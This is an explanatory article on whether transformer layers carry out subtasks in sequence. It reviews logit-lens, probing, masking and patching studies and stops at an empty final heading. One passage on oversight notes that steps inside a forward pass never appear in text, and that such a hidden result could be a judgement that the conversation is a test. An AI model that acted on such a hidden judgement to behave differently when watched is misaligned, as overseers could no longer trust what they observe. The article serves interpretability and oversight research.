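# Dividing a language model's computation by layer: what it offers interpretability and oversight

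## What does it mean to divide a language model's computation by layer?

A large language model is a program that takes text and predicts how it continues. Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass their input through a stack of similar processing stages called layers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers. Dividing the computation by layer means asking which layers do which part of the work. Suppose a model has to name the opposite of "fast" and write it with a capital letter. It might find "slow" in its middle layers and turn it into "Slow" in later ones, or it might produce "Slow" in some other way. Interpretability research, which tries to explain the behaviour of neural networks from their internal workings, has found evidence both for and against this kind of division between layers.

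### The transformer and the forward pass

A model first cuts its text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers it learned for that token in training. The layers then modify these vectors, which have hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write a sentence, the system picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs another forward pass.

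Each layer has two parts, an attention block and a feedforward block. The attention block moves information between token positions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "A report about the Impressionists", where the next word should be "has" and not "have" because the subject is "report". The model makes its prediction at the last position, and only attention can move the information that the subject is singular there from an earlier position. For each position, the attention block computes weights over that position and all earlier ones, transforms their vectors and takes the weighted sum. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights. The feedforward block then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each number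 in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix.

Neither block overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, so that at a given token position

h(l) = h(l−1) + attention output + feedforward output

where h(l) is the hidden state after layer l and h(0) is the token's initial vector. The feedforward block takes the sum of the first two terms as its input. (Both blocks also rescale their input first, a step that the formula leaves out.) Applied layer after layer, the formula makes every hidden state the sum of the initial vector and everything that the layers so far have added at that position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: no processing happens in the stream itself, and all layers communicate through it. After the last layer, the model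 multiplies the hidden state by its output matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The results are scores, or logits, and a function named softmax converts them into probabilities.

The formula means that information moves only from lower layers to higher ones within a forward pass. Layer 20 receives a sum that contains the outputs of layers 1 to 19, so it can use anything they have computed. Layer 5 can't use layer 20's result, because it has finished by the time layer 20 produces it. The same holds between positions, because attention in layer l takes in hidden states from layer l−1. What layer 20 computes at one word is available to layer 21 and above at the words that follow, but not to layer 5. A higher layer's result can reach a lower layer only through the text the model writes. Once the model's prediction becomes a written token, that token enters the next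 forward pass at the bottom of the stack, where every layer can use it.

A layer can also pass a result to layers beyond the next one. Elhage and colleagues point out that information stays in the residual stream until a later layer removes it, and they found hints that some components do this. *Talking Heads*, an analysis of communication between layers in two language models, found that the models write features into small subspaces of the stream, where later layers read them.

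So the architecture permits a sequence of dependent steps without forcing one. Ferrando and colleagues show this with a simplified model of two attention layers. If x is the initial vector and W1 and W2 stand for what the two layers do to it, the final hidden state is

x + xW1 + xW2 + xW1W2

Only the last term passes through both layers. In the term xW2, the second layer acts directly on the input, without using the first layer's output. A model with many layers could run long chains of computation in which each step depends on the one before, or many short computations in parallel, and we can find out which only by experimenting on trained models.

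### Four methods for looking inside

The logit lens applies the model's output matrix to a hidden state from an earlier layer to show which tokens the model would favour if it stopped there. This amounts to setting the contributions of all remaining layers to zero. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, credit the method, which dates from 2020, to a pseudonymous writer who found that the readings from successive layers of GPT-2 converged fairly steadily on the model's final prediction.

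In an invented example with vectors of two numbers, the task is again to give the capitalised opposite of "fast". The vocabulary has two tokens, with the output vectors "slow" = (1, 0) and "Slow" = (0.6, 1). A token's score is the dot product of its output vector and the hidden state. After a middle layer, the hidden state is (2, 0), so "slow" scores 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2 and "Slow" scores 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 1 = 1.2. The logit lens therefore shows "slow" at this layer, with a probability of 69 per cent. A later layer adds (0, 2), which makes the hidden state (2, 2). The score of "slow" is still 2, but "Slow" now scores 1.2 + 2 = 3.2 and has a probability of 77 per cent at the end.

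The scores add up this way because multiplication by the output matrix is linear. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) used the same property to treat each feedforward output as an update to a distribution over the vocabulary. In the two models they studied, GPT-2 and a smaller-scale model trained on Wikipedia text, the updates worked mostly by raising the scores of favoured tokens and much less by lowering those of rivals. In the invented example, "Slow" also wins because its own score rises.

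Different layers may represent the same information differently. If they do, the output matrix decodes earlier layers incorrectly, because it was fitted in training to the last one. The tuned lens corrects for this. For each layer, Belrose and colleagues train a matrix A and a vector b so that applying the logit lens to Ah + b, instead of h, gives a result as close as possible to the model's final distribution. The tuned lens therefore measures something slightly different from the logit lens, namely how much of the final prediction one can already derive from that layer. On a sample passage in GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model from 2021, the tuned lens gave interpretable results before layer 21, while the logit lens gave none.

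A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states to predict a labelled property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular. Researchers use it to test whether they can recover the property from the hidden state, even when no single token would express it. High accuracy does not show that the model itself uses the property.

Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run with a hidden state from another run and records how the output changes. This tests whether the output depends on what that state contains. In the invented example, a researcher could replace (2, 0) with (0, 0) just before the later layer. If that layer adds (0, 2) regardless, "Slow" still wins by 2 to 0, so the answer did not depend on "slow", even though the word was readable in the middle of the model. If the layer can produce the capitalised word only when "slow" is in the state, it adds nothing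 and "Slow" scores 0. Without the patch, the logit lens gives the same readings in both cases.

### Three different claims

Discussions of depth often run together three claims that need different evidence.

- Layers differ in general function. Averaged over a lot of text, early layers might deal mainly with word forms, for example, and the last layers mainly with preparing the output.
- Information becomes readable at a certain depth. A probe or a lens recovers some fact from layer 12 onwards, say, and fails to recover it before.
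- Layers carry out a problem's subtasks in order. The model computes an intermediate answer at one depth, and a deeper layer takes that answer as its input for the next subtask. This is layer-wise scheduling.

A model could satisfy the claim about general function and still solve every two-step problem in a single step, by using memorised associations between questions and answers. Also, if a probe for grammatical information first succeeds at layer 12, that doesn't prove that layer 12 worked the information out. All the information a model has about a sentence's grammar comes from the tokens it received and the weights it learned in training, so the layer may only have put that information into a form that a simple classifier can pick up.

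Layer-wise scheduling requires that the intermediate answer appear in an earlier layer and that the later subtask depend on it. Testing that dependence takes an intervention such as patching. Most direct tests on tasks with separable subtasks date from 2025 or later. The idea that computation is ordered by depth comes from older work, which dealt almost entirely with what information could be read from each layer.

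### From BERT to current models

That literature begins with BERT, a transformer that Google published in 2018. Unlike today's chat models, BERT lets every position use the whole sentence, including later words, and it learned by filling in masked words instead of continuing a text. Findings about BERT are now of historical interest, but the debate over them raised most of the difficulties the field still faces.

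Older language-processing software often analysed sentences in fixed stages. It tagged each word with its part of speech, parsed the grammar, picked out names, worked out who did what to whom (the semantic roles), and then linked expressions that refer to the same thing (coreference). In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) tested whether BERT's layers follow the same sequence. They trained probes for eight labelling tasks on the 24-layer version of BERT, without altering the model. First, they gave each probe a mixture of all the layers, let it learn how much weight to give each one, and used those weights to average the layer numbers into a "centre of gravity" for the task. Second, they trained a series of probes for each task, each with access to one more layer than the last, and used the gains in accuracy to estimate the layer at which a typical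 example is first labelled correctly. The tasks followed roughly the traditional order, with parts of speech earliest, then grammatical structure, semantic roles and coreference.

The order held on average, but some sentences departed from it. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes at first labelled Toronto as a place. In deeper layers, after the semantic-role probe had identified Toronto as the thing that got smoked, the label changed to an organisation, the sports team. Here an analysis that usually comes late in the pipeline was made before an earlier one was settled. Tenney and colleagues also warned that observing a pattern with a probe does not show how the model uses it.

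Two papers from 2020 raised doubts about how far layers specialise. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* looked more closely at part-of-speech tagging and found the information spread over more layers than a single peak in accuracy suggests. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* selected the neurons most useful for each linguistic task. These came from all layers in BERT but from fewer layers in the other models, so the degree of specialisation seemed to depend on the model.

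Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) made the most thorough challenge in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, where they ran statistical tests on the published numbers. A task's centre of gravity correlated only weakly with its place in the pipeline (r = 0.319, p = 0.44). Its expected layer correlated very strongly (r = 0.933, p = 0.0005), but they reject that measure. They argue that an average depth for the most semantic tasks describes no real location, because layer numbers are ranks and those tasks drew on nearly every layer. They add that the gain from one more layer peaked within the first four layers for all eight tasks, and at the first layer for six.

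Niu and colleagues then trained their own probe with 20 random seeds on ten tasks from another 2019 study of BERT. Across all ten tasks, depth and pipeline order had a moderate rank correlation of 0.503. Without the surface tasks, such as guessing the length of a sentence, the correlation fell to 0.134. The layer that the probe selected also varied between sentences and between seeds. They think the evidence fits equally well with surface, syntactic and semantic information being processed in parallel through all the layers. These results are strong evidence against a pipeline in which syntactic processing finishes before semantic processing begins, but they don't undermine the more modest finding that surface features are easiest to read in the lower layers.

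Results from current models differ from earlier findings but don't restore the pipeline account. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) trained classifiers on every layer of 25 modern language models in six languages. A word's identity was easier for a linear classifier to extract from early layers than from later ones, while its inflection, such as tense, stayed readable throughout.

In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) studied the much larger DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. They measured how similarly the model represents two sentences that share a grammatical template but have unrelated meanings, and how similarly it represents two paraphrases. On their scale, 0 means unrelated and 1 means that nearest neighbours coincide. Similarity between sentences with shared grammar was above 0.7 at every layer when the comparison kept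 word order. Similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and it didn't clearly fall again until the very last layers. They also isolated a sentence's meaning by averaging the hidden states of its translations into six languages. Subtracting that component hardly affected grammatical similarity, but subtracting the corresponding grammatical component noticeably reduced the similarity of paraphrases.

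Acevedo and colleagues say they partially confirm the old pipeline, and "partially" seems right. Meaning is strongest in one region of the network, but it does not replace grammar there. Their sentences had at most ten words, and they did not intervene while the model generated text. The result supports a difference in general function between layers but provides little evidence about whether a model solves a problem in steps.

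### Why an overseer might care

People who check whether an AI system behaves acceptably mostly read what it writes. Many models now write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning before the answer, and this gives overseers more to read. But the model produces each token with a complete forward pass, and the steps within that pass do not appear in the text. In the invented example, the reader sees "Slow" but not the intermediate answer "slow", which exists only as a hidden state. That intermediate answer is harmless, but another could be a judgement that the current conversation is a test.

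In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) compared models' answers with what can be read from their hidden states. In "John promised Mary to leave", John is the one who is to leave, although Mary is the nearer noun. Half of the study's 48 test items, written in English, Chinese and German, were of this kind, and each item offered two candidates. The smallest instruction-tuned model, Qwen3-0.6B, chose correctly on 25 per cent of these harder items in question form, well below chance. Applied to its hidden states, the logit lens reached 67 per cent and a linear probe 90 per cent. A 14-billion-parameter model from the same family, given a paraphrase task, got 58 per cent right, while the probe got 100 per cent.

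The benchmark is tiny, and the probe scores are somewhat inflated because they come from the best layer and the best choice of token positions. Even so, an overseer would have concluded from the answers alone that the models had no grasp of the construction, and would have overestimated what they do with it from the probe alone.

If a model does carry out subtasks in order through its layers, an overseer can look for an intermediate answer at a particular layer and intervene before it affects the output. The fixed number of layers would also limit how many successive steps, each depending on the last, the model can take between one token and the next.

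## What is the evidence that layers carry out subtasks in order?

Yang, Li and colleagues (EMNLP 2025) ran the most direct experiments in *Internal Chain-of-Thought*. They gave four language models 15 tasks with two subtasks each, such as naming the opposite of "fast" and capitalizing it. They concluded that the models work through the subtasks layer by layer without writing out any steps.

The conclusion combines two claims. The first is that a model learns the two subtasks from the examples in its prompt at different layers. The second is that the model then carries them out in order, so that "slow" appears in the middle layers and later layers turn it into "Slow". Only the second claim is about layer-wise scheduling, and it has less evidence.

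### The 15 tasks

Each prompt contains five examples followed by a new input, the query. Each example pairs an input with the finished output, such as "good" and "Bad". The prompt gives no instruction or intermediate answer, so the model has to infer from the examples that it should find an opposite and capitalise it. Yang and colleagues generated 500 prompts for each task, repeated the experiments with five random seeds and averaged the results. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B.

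In nine of the tasks, the model has to recall an opposite, a synonym, the capital of a country, the country of a landmark or the maker of a product, and then change the answer's letter case or translate it into French or Spanish. In the other six, it has to pick the last item or the only adjective from a list of three items, and then do something with it, such as name its capital or give its first letter.

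Each task is defined as a fixed sequence of steps, but a model might not follow that order, so Yang and colleagues record how often it gives partial answers as well as the correct one. For "fast", the correct answer is "Slow", and the partial answers are "slow" (the opposite without the capital letter) and "Fast" (the capital letter without the opposite). For a list of three countries, the correct answer is the capital of the last one, and the partial answers are the name of the last country and the capital of the first.

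### How a model takes a task from examples

Language models can often do a new task after seeing a few examples, with no change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. Yang and colleagues use the account proposed in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023), which divides in-context learning into a learning phase and an application phase. During learning, the lower layers condense the examples into a single vector that represents the rule, called a task vector. During application, the higher layers use this vector to process the query.

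Hendel and colleagues tested the idea on 18 simple tasks with one-token answers. For example, given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model should answer "Yellow". They replaced "Corn" with an unrelated word, "Plum", and saved the hidden state at the last arrow in a middle layer, so this vector could not contain anything about corn. Then they ran the model on "Corn →" without examples and inserted the vector at the arrow. The models kept about 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy they had with examples. With neither examples nor vector, their accuracy was only 10 to 20 per cent. In another test, the prompt contained examples of one task while the inserted vector came from a different task. The model mostly performed the vector's task, with accuracies of 77, 78 and 95 per cent on three pairs of tasks.

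If a vector can represent one rule, it might be possible to combine two rules by combining their vectors. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, using vectors extracted from a small set of attention heads. To build a vector for "capital of the last country in the list", they added the vectors for "copy the last item" and "capital of the first country" and subtracted the one for "copy the first item". In GPT-J, an open model from 2021, the combined vector produced the right capital 60 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent when the model saw ten examples instead. Combined vectors did worse than examples at giving the opposite of the last word (7 per cent against 25) and at translating the last word into French (6 per cent against 45). So researchers can separate and recombine some pairs of subtasks, but not others. They add the combined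 vector to the model all at once, so its success doesn't show which subtask the model does first.

These results come from models that are several years old, and later research has qualified them. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt, and says that how such vectors form and work is poorly understood. According to *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (2026), Dong and colleagues have proved that task vectors which researchers only add to a hidden state can express only "rank-one" predictors. This is a severe restriction, because a rank-one matrix turns every input into a multiple of the same vector. Several newer methods therefore compute a different vector, or a different adjustment to attention, for each input. One fixed vector for each rule is an approximation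 that works for simple tasks, the kind that Yang and colleagues study.

The same paper cites Yin and Steinhardt's finding that in-context learning depends mainly on the heads that produce function vectors, and that the layers containing the relevant heads vary with the task. This makes the learning claim more plausible, because two subtasks could then use heads in different layers. But it does not show that a model learns the subtasks separately when they always appear together in the examples.

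### Hiding the examples from a chosen layer onward

To find out when a model learns each subtask, Yang and colleagues use layer-from context masking, a method from *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models* (Sia, Mueller and Duh, 2024). The method blocks attention to the examples from a chosen layer l onward by adding minus infinity to the attention scores of all their tokens, so that the softmax function gives these tokens a weight of zero. The model then has to finish the task using the information that the query's positions received from the examples below layer l, which remains in the residual stream.

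Sia and colleagues tested models on translation between English and French, hiding the examples in the prompt from a chosen layer onward. When they started at a low layer, the translations were worthless. As they moved the starting layer up through the middle of the model, quality rose in steep jumps, and above a certain layer, hiding the examples made almost no difference. In the main results for the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, this plateau began at about layers 13 to 15 of 32. In GPT-Neo, which also has 32 layers, it began at about layer 25.

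They also ran a control that hid the sentence to be translated along with the examples. The models needed to attend to the sentence for many more layers than to the examples, and GPT-Neo and LLaMA never fully matched their normal performance. At the plateau, the model has identified the task as translation but hasn't finished translating. Hiding only the examples therefore measures the layer by which a model learns a task, and the model can keep carrying out the task well above that layer.

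For the query "fast", the test that Yang and colleagues run goes as follows.

- They hide the examples from an early layer onward. The query's positions have taken almost nothing from the examples, so the model doesn't know what to do with "fast" and gives neither "slow" nor "Slow".
- They hide the examples from a middle layer onward. The model has learned that it should give the opposite but not that it should capitalise it, and answers "slow".
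- They hide the examples from a late layer onward. By then the model has learned both subtasks, and answers "Slow".

If we plot accuracy against the layer where masking starts, the curve for "slow" falls while the curve for "Slow" rises, and the two cross. Yang and colleagues call this the "X-shape" and report it across their composite tasks in the four models. They contrast it with a model that learns the whole task in one go, which would move straight from useless output to "Slow" as masking started later.

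The X-shape is good evidence that the model can use information about the opposite before it can use information about the capital letter. It's weaker evidence for two separate stages of learning, because one gradual process with a different threshold for each rule would produce the same crossing curves. The model might gather information about both rules in every layer from 10 to 20, but need more evidence to capitalise a word than to replace it with its opposite, because most words in ordinary text have no capital. In that case, if researchers hid the examples from layer 15 onward, the model would again answer "slow".

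The test also doesn't show when the model carries out either subtask. In the middle case, the model loses access to the examples at layer l but can still use all the remaining layers to produce "slow". In an undisturbed run, it might apply neither rule until it has learned both, then go from "fast" to "Slow" in one step. The middle case also forces the model to answer after taking in only half of its task, which never happens in normal use.

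Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of tasks helped separate the stages. Most of the tasks pair subtasks of clearly different kinds, such as recalling a fact and then changing the letters, and they think this probably widened the gap between the points at which the model learns each subtask. They expect masking to separate the stages less clearly when there are more subtasks or the subtasks are more similar.

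### Hiding constraints in longer instructions

Yang and colleagues repeated the masking test on TRACE, a benchmark for following complex instructions, to see whether the result held outside their own tasks. Zhang, Yu and colleagues built TRACE in *IOPO* (2024) by prompting a language model to add several constraints to simple instructions, arrange the expanded instructions into a fixed structure, and check the result. One prompt asks for an introduction to Beijing that must be in JSON, a format for structured data, contain only objective facts, and use a certain character encoding.

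In the test, Yang and colleagues used 69 prompts, each with three kinds of constraint: what to include, what format to use, and what tone and style to adopt. They hid the constraints from layer l onward and left the task description visible throughout. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote the answers, and DeepSeek-V3 scored from 0 to 10 how well each answer met each constraint. The format score rose sharply when l was between 17 and 20. The scores for inclusion and for tone and style rose gradually, with no clear point at which the model took these constraints in.

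They read this as further support for sequential learning, and suggest that knowing the layers could help people steer how a model responds to a single instruction. But the three kinds of constraint don't form a sequence. A model can write in JSON without first settling the tone of its answer, but it needs "slow" before it can produce "Slow" in two steps. Pieces of information can become usable at different depths without any of them being an input to another. The task in the TRACE test has no intermediate answer, so the test could not have detected any such dependence.

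The TRACE result is also harder to interpret because the answers are longer. In the 15 two-step tasks, the answer is about a word long, so most of the work has to happen within one forward pass. A TRACE answer takes many forward passes, and each can draw on the text written so far. Once a model has written the opening bracket of a JSON object, that bracket can lead it to continue in JSON even if it can no longer attend to the constraint. A sharp rise in the format score could therefore reflect the depth at which the model gets the information it needs to start its answer. With only 69 prompts, one model and an automatic judge, the result is best taken as a sign that masking affects different constraints differently.

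### Moving a rule into another prompt

Cross-task patching, the other test of the learning claim, checks whether a model represents a subtask in a form that also works outside the composite task. Yang and colleagues ran each model on 100 prompts for a composite task and averaged the hidden states at the last position after each layer. They then gave the model a prompt for only one subtask, such as finding an opposite, without any examples. At one layer, they replaced the hidden state at the last position with the average from the composite task. If this helps the model give opposites, the average must contain information about that rule. They tried every layer and tested each subtask on 500 prompts kept separate from the data used for the averages.

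The score, which they call subtask vector strength, is

strength = (best patched accuracy − accuracy without examples) / (accuracy with five examples − accuracy without examples)

Suppose a model gives the right opposite for 10 per cent of words without examples and for 90 per cent with five examples. It gets 30 per cent right with the patch at layer 10, 74 per cent at layer 14 and 20 per cent at layer 22. The formula uses the best of these, so the strength is (74 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.8. A strength of 0 means the patch did not help, and a strength of 1 means it helped as much as five examples. The strength can be slightly above 1 if the patch works better than the examples.

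The table gives results for seven of the 15 tasks. In each cell, the strength of the subtask named first in the row comes before the slash. The bottom row gives each model's mean across all 30 strengths, calculated from Yang and colleagues' full published results.

| Composite task | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite, then capitalise | 0.92 / 0.24 | 0.26 / 0.35 | 0.83 / 0.03 | 0.87 / 0.34 |
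| Capital of a country, then lower case | 0.88 / 0.49 | 0.20 / 0.45 | 0.49 / 0.34 | 1.02 / 0.31 |
| Opposite, then Spanish | 0.91 / 0.45 | 0.35 / 0.69 | 0.86 / 0.57 | 0.70 / 0.70 |
| Country of a landmark, then French | 0.93 / 0.02 | 0.96 / 0.02 | 0.92 / 0.02 | 0.87 / 0.00 |
| Last of three countries, then its capital | 0.44 / 0.98 | 0.32 / 0.99 | 0.37 / 0.97 | 0.26 / 0.99 |
| Last of three landmarks, then its country | 0.03 / 0.94 | 0.00 / 0.96 | 0.05 / 0.91 | 0.03 / 0.96 |
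| Last of three words, then capitalise | 0.44 / 0.99 | 0.12 / 0.99 | 0.26 / 1.00 | 0.56 / 0.98 |
| Mean over all 15 tasks | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

Yang and colleagues report an average strength of 0.66 for Llama-3.1-8B and conclude that most composite tasks yield subtask vectors that transfer to a significant degree. However, 0.66 is the mean of the six tasks in the paper's main text. Over all 15 tasks, the same model averages 0.60, and the other three models average less.

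In each of the six tasks, one subtask has a strength between 0.88 and 1.01 and the other between 0.24 and 0.49, so no subtask is near the average of 0.66. The remaining nine tasks also have one strong and one weak subtask in Llama-3.1-8B, with some of the weaker values close to zero. The pattern is less regular in other models. In Mistral-7B, neither part of "opposite, then capitalise" transfers well, and in Llama-3.2-3B, both parts of "opposite, then Spanish" reach 0.70. The weaker subtask has a strength of 0.05 or less in 15 of the 60 combinations of task and model.

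Which subtask transfers well varies by task. In Llama-3.1-8B, it is the first subtask in all nine tasks that start with a knowledge subtask, and the second in all six that start with a list subtask. Capitalising has a strength of 0.24 when it follows finding an opposite, but 0.99 when it follows picking the last word. Yang and colleagues suggest that the type of subtask may matter, or that the model may tie the second subtask closely to the result of the first.

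The results for the list tasks have a simpler explanation. Each prompt for capitalising on its own contains a single word, which is also the last item of a one-word list. A model that applied the whole composite rule, "take the last word and capitalise it", would therefore get every one of these prompts right. The same goes for naming the capital of a single country or the opposite of a single adjective. High strengths on these tasks show that the averaged hidden state carries the composite task, but not that the model has divided it into two rules.

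The knowledge tasks give better evidence. If the patch made a model carry out both steps of "opposite, then capitalise", the model would answer "Slow" to "fast", which counts as wrong when the subtask is only to give the opposite. A strength of 0.92 therefore means that at some layer the averaged state makes the model give opposites without capitalising them, as we would expect if the model learned the opposite rule first. The weak result for capitalising also fits this order. If the model adds the capitalising rule to a state that already contains the opposite rule, the patch would produce "slow" or "Slow", but never "Fast", which is the correct answer for capitalising alone.

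But this is better evidence for a state that gains rules as it passes through the layers than for two separate vectors that each work alone. The strongest evidence for separate vectors comes from the "opposite, then Spanish" task in Llama-3.2-3B, where the patch can make the model find opposites without translating them and can also make it translate words without reversing their meaning.

The cross-task patching score also records only the accuracy at the best layer, not which layer that was. Two subtasks would get the same scores whether both reached 0.9 at layer 14 or one did so at layer 12 and the other at layer 20. The learning claim therefore relies on the masking test for evidence that the depths differ.

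### Reading the two answers from successive layers

To test the execution claim, Yang and colleagues leave the examples visible and don't alter the run. They apply the logit lens at the last position after every layer and record how highly it ranks the partial answers and the final answer among all tokens. They score each answer token by its reciprocal rank, which is 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/10 for tenth. They average these scores over the 500 prompts for each task and plot the averages by layer. They do the same for the separate outputs of the attention and feedforward blocks.

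In the main example, the model must give a country's capital in lower case, such as "paris" for "France". In Llama-3.1-8B, the capitalized form "Paris" ranks highest in the middle layers, and "paris" overtakes it a few layers later. Yang and colleagues describe this pattern as consistent across their tasks and interpret the crossing point as the place where the model moves from one subtask to the next.

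The result shows an order in what researchers can read from the layers, but as in the invented example with "slow" and "Slow", the readings could look the same whether or not the later layers use "Paris" to make "paris". Yang and colleagues did not remove the intermediate answer from a running model and check whether the final answer disappeared. Their patching experiment moves averaged states into other prompts, which tests whether a rule transfers but not whether one step depends on another. The claim that layers carry out subtasks in order therefore rests on the logit lens alone, which has known weaknesses.

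Averaging over 500 prompts can also hide differences between countries. If the intermediate answer (such as "Paris") has a mean reciprocal rank of 0.5 at some layer, it could rank second for every country, or first for half of them and very low for the rest. In the second case, the average curve could still rise and fall smoothly even though the intermediate answer appears for only some countries.

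Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) looked at individual prompts as well as averages in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*. They studied 18 two-step tasks, one of which, finding an opposite and translating it into Spanish, also appears in the other benchmark. They put ten examples in each prompt and reported mainly on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3, counting only prompts where the model could solve each step separately as well as the whole task. If the layers carry out the steps in order, then for "bogus" the English opposite "authentic" should become readable before the Spanish "auténtico". The average showed this order clearly, and nearly every prompt for the task had a readable intermediate answer. A second decoding method gave similar results.

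This is a partial replication by a separate group with its own data. It also addresses a concern about the tasks that only change the case of letters. "Paris" and "paris" are two written forms of one name, so a model might hold a single representation of the city that the logit lens reads as "Paris" until the last layers settle the spelling. An English word and its Spanish translation differ more than those two forms do. But Khandelwal and Pavlick did not find the pattern in every task. When the model was given a film and had to produce its director's birth year, they could not detect any sign of the director, even though the model answered correctly.

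### Does "Slow" need "slow"?

*Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (September 2026) reports an experiment that removes an earlier result to see what happens to a later one. The experiment uses Llama-3.1-8B, one of the four models Yang and colleagues tested, on a task about months.

The paper uses analysis of variance, a statistical technique that splits the differences between hidden states into parts that depend on single factors and parts that depend on combinations of them. In this kind of notation, AB is the joint effect of two factors and ABC is the joint effect of three. AB affects the model's behaviour at an earlier depth than ABC, but according to the paper, this does not establish that ABC depends on AB. For the same reason, the experiments of Yang and colleagues do not establish their conclusion.

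The researchers therefore removed AB at layer 15, let the model run normally from there, and repeated the analysis at every later layer. In the unmodified model, two measures of ABC rose sharply around layer 18. After the removal, neither rose at that depth. One recovered slightly in later layers, and the other remained much lower than normal. Layer-wise scheduling requires this kind of dependence, and this result is stronger evidence than any logit lens reading. However, the researchers tested one model and one subject, and they measured the effect on a later representation, not on the model's final answer.

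The size of the models limits all of these findings. Yang and colleagues say it's an open question whether their results hold for larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude. They also think different training data or a different design might lead to a different pattern. Khandelwal and Pavlick extended their decoding to models with up to 13 billion parameters, which is still small. The experiment on months also doesn't settle what happens in the 15 tasks. The corresponding test for "fast" would be to remove "slow" at the layer where it ranks highest and count how often the model still answers "Slow".

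## Do models always compute an intermediate answer first?

Models compute an intermediate answer for some two-step questions and show no detectable sign of one for others. Sometimes they seem to use an intermediate answer and a direct route at the same time. Most of the evidence comes from two-hop questions, which require two facts in sequence. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a person would recall that Stevie Wonder sang "Superstition" and then that his mother was called Lula. A language model could take the same two steps within one forward pass, or it could have learned to connect "Superstition" and "mother" with "Lula" without identifying Stevie Wonder.

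### Early evidence for two steps

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) tested three LLaMA-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, on 45,595 prompts of this kind. These models are now several generations old, but the study shaped later work by testing each step separately.

The test of the first step compared "the singer of 'Superstition'" with a phrase about another song, such as "the singer of 'Thriller'". If the model works out who the singer is, the logit lens should give "Stevie" a higher score at the end of the first phrase than at the end of the second. At the best layer, this happened in 71 per cent of cases in the smallest model and 78 per cent in the largest, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

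To test the second step, the researchers shifted the hidden state slightly in the direction that raises the score of "Stevie". If the model uses the singer's identity to find his mother, its predictions should move closer to those it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The predictions moved closer in 64 per cent of cases in the smallest model and 61 per cent in the largest, again at the best layer. Larger models were therefore better at the first step but not at the second.

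Both tests succeeded together in up to 46 per cent of cases in the smallest model, compared with 25 per cent by chance. The results also varied a lot with the kind of question, and in the largest model 12 of the 52 kinds passed the threshold for strong evidence of both steps. According to the paper's abstract, models use the two-step route for such questions more than 80 per cent of the time, but the threshold for the two steps together was 64 per cent (0.8 × 0.8). These results are moderate evidence that a two-step route exists, but they don't show that the models mainly rely on it.

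### Where the two steps happen

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for both the intermediate and the final answer within a single run. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the intermediate answer is John Lennon and the final answer is Yoko Ono. They first removed questions that a model could answer from a fragment, such as "The spouse of Imagine is", and then studied six models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters.

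The researchers used Patchscopes to read the hidden states. This method has the model describe its own hidden state in words. A second prompt contains a few names with short descriptions and ends in a placeholder, which is replaced with a hidden state from the original question. The model then continues the text. If it writes "John Lennon", the state contained information about him. Patchscopes can detect an entity in early layers where the logit lens doesn't rank its name near the top.

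In Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, Biran and colleagues could read the intermediate answer at the position of "Imagine" in 46 per cent of the questions that the model answered correctly, first at layer 8.9 on average. They could read the final answer at the last word of the prompt in 74 per cent of cases, first at layer 13.5 on average. In all six models, the intermediate answer appeared at an earlier layer than the final answer on average.

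They also blocked attention from the last word to "Imagine" over seven layers at a time and checked whether the answer changed. This test and two decoding methods found signs of information moving between the two positions in 78 to 97 per cent of correctly answered questions, mostly in the middle layers. These figures are generous because a case counted if any one of the three methods detected something.

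The two steps therefore seem to happen at different positions as well as different depths. Lower layers find John Lennon at "Imagine", attention carries the result to the end of the prompt, and higher layers find Yoko Ono there. The order is less clear at the last word alone, where the intermediate answer first became readable after the final answer, on average, in three of the six models. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the intermediate answer first became readable at layer 35.2 on average, and the final answer at layer 30.7. These averages cover different sets of questions, so the order may not have reversed within any one question. But anyone who looked only at the last word could easily have missed the first step.

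### Running a state through the lower layers again

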